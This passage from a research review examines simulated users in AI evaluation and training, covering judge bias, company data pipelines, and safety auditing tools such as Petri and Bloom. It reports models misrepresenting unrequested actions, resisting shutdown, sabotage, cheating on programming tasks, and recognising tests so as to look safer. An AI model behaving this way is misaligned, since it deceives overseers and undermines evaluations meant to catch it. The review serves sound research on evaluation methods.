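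Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers its own student in 60%. Each student wins 60% of the time with its teacher as judge and 40% with the other judge, for an average of 50%. The teacher's figure is 10 points above that average, or 20% of it, so the leakage score for the pair is 20%. The researchers' results, averaged over two sets of test questions, were:

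| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B as student | Qwen-2.5-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it would be near zero even if both judges favored the same features of both students' writing. The near-zero score in the bottom row therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are neutral.

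The bias grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and it was strongest on subjective questions. This is a concern for simulated conversations because judges often rate empathy or helpfulness. AMIE's early training is an extreme case, since one model played every role and rated its own progress. The risk is less direct in reinforcement learning with a frozen simulated user, because the assistant doesn't learn to write the user's messages, but a related judge's preferences can still influence the assistant through the reward.

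### Needs that no model mentions

All these measurements concern questions that someone put to the models. A simulation can also go wrong because nobody raises the question.

Suppose the real Dana has a broken wrist and can't carry a parcel to the post office. She needs the shop to collect the kettle, but would mention this only if the assistant asked how she planned to send it back. The model-written hidden instructions for the simulated Dana omit this need, so she never mentions it and the assistant never offers a collection. The judge's checklist, written by another model, omits it too. The database contains the right return request and the conversation scores 1, although the real Dana would still be unable to send the kettle back.

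The joint-error formula can't detect this failure, because it applies only to questions that both models have answered. Models with unrelated errors about refund policy could still all fail to take the wrist into account. In training, an assistant would get no reward for asking about collection and might lose reward if the question lengthened the conversation.

The evidence for such omissions is indirect, but ordinary scoring does miss many of simulated users' mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant and changed the simulated user. Average success ranged from 64% to 80%, a spread similar to the one Seshadri and colleagues found. When the simulated user strayed from its goal, the assistant's success fell by about 52 points, so that fault was visible in the score. But the most common fault, giving away information too early, changed success by only 4 points on average.

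In *ARGUS* (2026), 48% to 61% of the successes with conventional simulators came from conversations in which the simulated user broke its instructions, for example by revealing a later request early or accepting whatever a struggling assistant offered. Some of those assistants might have succeeded anyway, but the success score alone isn't enough to tell which.

A test can include unspoken needs on purpose. In *AcCoRD* (2026), simulated shoppers and travellers deflect general questions and reveal some preferences only when the assistant raises the specific subject. This gives an assistant a reason to ask about collection, provided that the scenario's author thought of it. Scenario authors are more likely to find such needs in people's reports than in another model's suggestions. In *MIMESIS*, for instance, participants' private notes showed that the most common difficulty was a standard the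 person had never stated.

### Changing the simulator, the assistant and the judge

To find out how much it matters in simulation whether the models are related, researchers would have to vary the model in each of the three roles independently. Three model families would make 27 combinations, and each would need a measure of success that doesn't rely on a model's rating. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though several studies have varied the model in one or two of the roles.

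Many studies only re-score finished conversations with different judges. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), judges from three model families ranked the assistants almost identically. Compared with a Gemini judge, the Qwen judge scored Qwen assistants 6.8% higher and other assistants 1.3% higher, while a Claude judge showed no sign of favouring its own family. Re-scoring can't show whether the simulated user made the conversation easier for an assistant from its own family, because the user's messages are already fixed.

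Other studies change which model simulates the user. *HAS-Bench* (2026) kept the assistant, tasks and judge the same and found that a simulated user's participation helped with every simulator tested, though by different amounts. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) repeated its main findings with simulators from a second model family and, separately, with a second judge. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests emotional support, the simulated user also gives the score. Both of its simulators rated their own model higher. With those models left out, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking.

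*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) came closest to varying the simulated human, the assistant and the judge together. It tested 25 versions of assistants from six companies on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, with two simulated users and four judges, and compared the judges' rankings of the assistants with a success check that relied mostly on the database. Changing the simulated user from a Claude model to a GPT model hardly affected how well the judge's ranking matched real success (the correlation was 0.94 with Claude and 0.93 with GPT). But the study changed the simulator and the judge one at a time, so it couldn't test whether a related simulator and judge are worse together than either alone.

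Bodhwani and colleagues found family bias in the judges. On a seven-point scale, the average gap between Claude assistants' scores and other assistants' scores was 0.75 points more favourable to Claude when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge than when GPT-5.5 was. The researchers attribute this to Opus favouring its own family, but some of the difference could come from GPT-5.5 favouring OpenAI's assistants, which were among the others.

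The rankings were reliable mainly because the assistants differed so much. Among 87 pairs of nearly equal assistants, the main judge preferred the one that solved fewer tasks in 27 cases, or 31%. Averaging the scores of all four judges, which came from two companies, also gave 27 errors, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores were too close to call reduced the error rate among the rest to 14.8%.

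*Claw-Eval* (2026) ran new conversations with three assistants, each time using one model as both simulated user and judge. The scores are pass^3 (success in all three attempts).

| Model playing user and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro as assistant | GPT-5.4 as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
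| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude was the most successful assistant in every row. GPT-5.4 lost less than the others when its own family played both user and judge, but Gemini lost slightly more, so there is no consistent family advantage. The samples are small. Every score is a multiple of 1/38, which suggests 38 tasks, so Claude's 2.6-point lead in the first row would be a single task. The user and judge also changed together, so we can't tell which of them lowered the scores.

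Even researchers who recommend separating the roles find it hard to do. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the simulator, judge and assistant to come from different model families, but it uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as both simulator and main judge, and the 17 assistants it tests include Gemini models. The replacement judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is also one of the 17.

### Checks that use different evidence

Human raters can make the same mistakes as AI judges. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people read 150 transcripts and rate how satisfied the customer would be. Their ratings correlated strongly with those of two AI judges (about 0.83 and 0.85), but had almost no relationship with whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfactory, about the same rate as in the whole sample. A polite false claim of success can mislead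 a person as easily as a model. The human-sample correction described earlier would therefore make a simulated satisfaction score a better estimate of human satisfaction, but not of task success.

Judges did better with different instructions and more evidence. Of all the conversations, 40% failed. When a judge saw only the conversation and rated how it felt, 33% of the conversations it approved had failed. That fell to 20% when the same judge also saw the customer's goal and the assistant's tool calls, and had to consider whether the problem was solved.

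More evidence isn't always enough, though. In another *Claw-Eval* experiment, a judge that read the transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations that a program had found by applying fixed rules to the activity logs. The judge missed the same 12 when it was also given the complete logs.

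## What laboratories and companies report doing

Most company documents about simulated users, like medical case reports, describe what was done and what happened next, without a comparison group. They show that a developer uses the method and how, but rarely whether it works better than an alternative. If a model trained partly on simulated customers performs well, that is only weak evidence that the simulated customers helped.

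### Simulated customers in training data

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used simulated users to produce training data. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. It created thousands of assistants by combining these tools with different instructions, then generated tasks for each assistant, with criteria for success. Models also wrote personas for the simulated users, who differed in their preferences and ways of talking. Another program imitated the tools, kept track of what each call changed and sometimes made a call fail. A judge checked every conversation against the criteria, and Moonshot trained on the ones that passed. The method produced tens of thousands of examples.

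Moonshot trained Kimi K2 to imitate these conversations, so at this stage the model couldn't discover a simulated user's weaknesses by trial and error. But keeping only the successful conversations can make the users in the training data easier, on average, than the ones Moonshot designed. For example, if half the simulated users are cooperative and half are difficult, and the assistant succeeds with 80% of the cooperative users and 40% of the difficult ones, difficult users make up only a third of the remaining conversations.

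Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, and for programming tasks it added real environments that run the model's code. These environments make the tools more realistic, but not the simulated users. Moonshot does not compare the simulated users with people in its account of the method.

The chipmaker NVIDIA reports generating 279,116 customer-service conversations in 838 subject areas for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), up from 15,588 in five areas for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. The average per area fell from about 3,100 to about 330, so most of the growth came from adding subject areas. Models invent the subject area, the company's policy, its tools, and the customers with their backgrounds and requests. Each scenario runs 16 times, with models playing the assistant, the customer and the company's software. NVIDIA keeps the successful conversations but drops any scenario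 in which all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail. This removes many of the easiest customers, since an assistant with a 95% chance of success on each attempt will succeed in all 16 about 44% of the time.

A model also decides which conversations succeeded, so mistakes it shares with the assistant stay in the data. In the earlier example, where the assistant and the judge each err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, filtering would reduce the share of faulty conversations from 20% to about 12%.

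For more general tool use, NVIDIA created another 1.5 million records of simulated conversations and tool calls. The model playing the user receives a persona from a collection of imaginary Americans and makes up a task that suits the persona and the available tools can solve. Real users don't know what the tools can do and often ask for something impossible. A rule-based check and model judges check the tool calls for errors, but neither would detect that the requests fit the tools better than real users' requests do.

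*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds ordinary chats. They start from prompts in public collections such as WildChat, and GLM-5, the model that writes the candidate answers, also plays the user in later turns. As the user, it follows hand-written strategies, such as asking for clarification, challenging an assumption or applying the answer to a new situation. Starting from real prompts is sensible, since real opening messages improved the assistants that Suh and colleagues trained. However, the strategies NVIDIA lists all continue the conversation, and none has the user lose interest.

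NVIDIA also puts some mediocre replies into the earlier turns and trains the model only on the last reply, so that it learns to recover from a bad start. The simulated user has to respond believably to the mediocre replies, but prompted simulators tend to be too forgiving of them. NVIDIA's descriptions of these methods don't include a test of this with people.

### Petri and Bloom

Simulated users can also try to provoke bad behaviour. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, gives a model called the auditor a short description of a situation to explore. An invented example is a pharmacy's AI assistant that must choose between admitting a dosing mistake and hiding it. The auditor writes the tested model's instructions, plays the customer and makes up the result of every tool call. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A judge then scores the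 transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran every scenario once as the auditor, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per tested model. In these tests, Grok 4 was unusually likely to take unrequested actions and then misrepresent them when the simulated user asked about them.

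These scores don't estimate how often a model misbehaves with real customers. Anthropic cautions that their absolute size depends on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour, a largely arbitrary number. Comparisons between models are more meaningful but still somewhat noisy. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor by default invents different users and data on every run, so two models tested on "the same" scenario may face quite different situations.

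*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the release of Petri's current version, its third, in May 2026, when a nonprofit took over development. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri has over 170 built-in scenarios, according to Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*.

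Petri is used to find problems, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how common a known problem is across many scenarios. *Bloom* has four stages. A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user and the tools. A judge then rates each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score at least 7.

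The researchers tested 16 models for four behaviours, running three sets of 100 rollouts for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Only a quarter of the rollouts, those testing whether the model would encourage a user's delusions, used a simulated person over several turns. The tests for sabotage and resistance to shutdown had no simulated user, and the test for whether the model favoured itself used a single message.

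To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their labels, the highest of 11 models. With so few transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two models. The check covers only whether the judge recognises bad behaviour, not whether the simulated user is believable.

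Another check comes closer to testing the whole system. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd habits, such as flattery or becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on. For nine of the ten habits, Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed just as often.

The result also depended on which model played the user. The model instructed to grow more cheerful scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher when other models did. A developer who tested only with GPT-5 could have missed the behavior that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

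### When the tested model recognises the simulation

An AI model that recognises a simulated user may change its behaviour. In a safety test, it would probably become more cautious, and so look safer than it is with real people. Developers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Some clues come from the task, such as an assistant suddenly receiving secret documents and unusual authority, and others come from poor simulation, such as an implausible user or inconsistent tool results. Petri 2.0 addresses poor simulation with a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem unrealistic to be rewritten. Anthropic also added detail to the scenarios by hand. The two changes together reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

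That measure misses cases where a model suspects a test without saying so. As a side effect, the more realistic scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among routine work, and some models never noticed them. Those models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, which could look like better behaviour.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a judge a simulated conversation beside a real one and asked it to pick out the simulation. This test doesn't depend on what the tested model says. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. The researchers gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and program code to work from. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* gave the auditor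 a model that imitates how WildChat users write, then used the same measure for tests of flattery.

| What the simulation covered | What changed | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming task that can't be solved honestly | Real prompts, tools and code | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Threat to shut the model down | More detailed scenario | near 0% | 15.0% |
| Threat to shut the model down, detailed scenario | Real prompts, tools and code | 15.0% | 19.3% |
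| Flattery test, first message only | Human-like writing | 23% | 47% |

(The tests used different sets of real conversations, so the rates aren't comparable from one kind of test to another.)

The result for flattery looks like a success, but the human-like writing did not make complete conversations any harder to recognise. The judge's reasoning helps to explain why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases before the change and 7% afterwards, but still described the conversations as too tidy. In one case, it included the comment that people in a mental health crisis "rarely follow such a neat narrative arc". The simulated user was still an auditor with a plan, which better wording didn't hide. Developers who judge a simulator by how well it predicts a person's next message could miss this problem.

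*Measuring eval awareness* found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second, which biases the win rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, changing the order moved the average win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points, more than the improvement Kissane and colleagues measured with programming tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, it moved by 7 to 9 points. Showing the judge every pair in both orders would remove much of this bias from the average.

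Judges can also mistake real people for simulations. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations, and it judged those with harmful requests the least realistic. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller Claude model real harmful requests to answer, the models mentioned being tested about 1% of the time. Even a perfectly realistic test could therefore arouse suspicion, because real harmful requests sometimes do.

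Making tests more realistic has not changed models' behaviour in a consistent direction. Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the programming tasks. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor drafted each message several times, and the tested model criticised the drafts and picked the most realistic. The win rate tripled for three of the four models tested but stayed below 50%. Concerning behaviour increased slightly in two Claude models and decreased slightly in GPT-5.5. The method also relies on honest criticism from the tested model, which a model trying to recognise tests might not give.

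The paper's other technique, Dish, is now an add-on to Petri 3.0. Dish runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, this makes the system prompt and tool descriptions real, but the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. The auditor also writes the user's messages.

### Replaying real users

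OpenAI avoids some of these problems by using real conversations instead of simulated users. In a method it calls Deployment Simulation, it has a new model respond in past conversations with an older model before the new one is released, with measures to protect privacy. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave, revealed new kinds of misbehaviour and made tests harder for models to distinguish from real use.

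*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares its forecasts with rates of misbehaviour in actual use after release, a comparison that most of the other accounts lack. It identifies unrealistic simulated tool results as the main obstacle to better forecasts.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that public chat collections were also informative about misbehaviour in real use. The paper presents these collections as a complement to invented prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests.

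Like any log, a replayed conversation can't show how the person would have responded to the new model's reply. A developer can use replayed conversations to estimate how often a model gives dangerous advice in a single reply, but needs people or a simulator to find out whether a user would argue, give in or leave.

### Simulated consumers and practice workplaces

Some companies sell simulated people as a replacement for market research. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, July 2026) reported that investors had valued Simile, a year-old company in Palo Alto, at $2 billion. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's "agentic twins" to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile's other clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront.

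Simile claims an accuracy of 85% to 99%. Dina notes that the figures are the company's own and that the idea behind the product is contested. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the questions. If 90% of customers would answer yes, a program that always answers yes is 90% accurate. CVS's problem resembles the one in the Swedish vaccination trial, where a forecast of no effect did at least as well as the models' forecasts. Using 400,000 twins also doesn't remove any bias in their answers.

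*Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents*, from the open-source project MatrAIx, offers about one persona for every person on Earth. Developers can have the personas answer surveys and try out chatbots, websites and apps. The personas draw on 1,290 attributes, and the project lists more than 1,000 applications. It gives these counts without a measure of how closely the personas match people.

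It is easy to produce many personas, since 33 yes-or-no attributes allow 8.6 billion combinations. Nobody is likely to use them all, because one conversation with each would cost about $2 billion at the 2024 price of $0.23 per conversation. Personas all played by the same model may also be too similar to one another, as the simulated Kuaishou users were.

Simile and MatrAIx help companies test products, whereas Plato, a San Francisco company, builds simulated workplaces where AI systems learn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reported in October 2026 that Plato pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, in fields such as customer support, accounting and healthcare administration. AI laboratories use the simulations to test agents and train them by trial and error, without touching real money or records. The training firm micro1 plans to spend $1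 billion on company data for similar environments, and Patronus AI raised $50 million in June to test agents in simulated settings.

An error in a simulated human can do more harm in training than in testing. If Simile's twins respond too favorably to reminder messages, CVS may choose a poor reminder, but it can find that out by trying the message on some patients. An agent in training may learn to exploit the error, as in the voucher example. Plato says it guards against this by checking both the result and how the agent reached it.

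Paying accountants to describe their work should also give a simulation details that a model wouldn't generate on its own, much as participants' notes did for *MIMESIS*. But the article describes copies of software and tasks, and a simulation can copy a firm's accounting program accurately and still misrepresent a client who forgets to send receipts. The article also doesn't report whether agents trained in Plato's simulated offices do better in real ones. Plato plans to use part of its new funding to try agents on real tasks, which could provide that evidence.

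### What a simulated conversation costs

Few organisations publish the cost of simulation next to the cost of using people. In two research projects that did, *SimulatorArena* and *AlpacaFarm*, people cost about 50 times as much as simulation.

The companies mostly report counts, such as the number of conversations or personas, or the staff time they saved. Anthropic says Petri can test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort", and Gupta and colleagues designed and ran their four Bloom tests in a few days. These savings are useful to researchers, but the figures exclude the cost of computing.

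Realism adds to that cost. Ordinary Petri had to run for 235 turns instead of 30 to use as much computing as the most thorough version of the method that redrafts each message. To save money, the researchers used only 50 of 149 suitable scenarios in those experiments.

Checking a simulation against people is expensive per conversation but doesn't require many conversations. At *SimulatorArena*'s rate of $5 to $6 each, 200 human conversations would cost $1,000 to $1,200. Price is therefore a poor reason for a company with a large simulation budget to skip the comparison, though finding suitable people can be much harder when the simulated user is a patient or a specialist.
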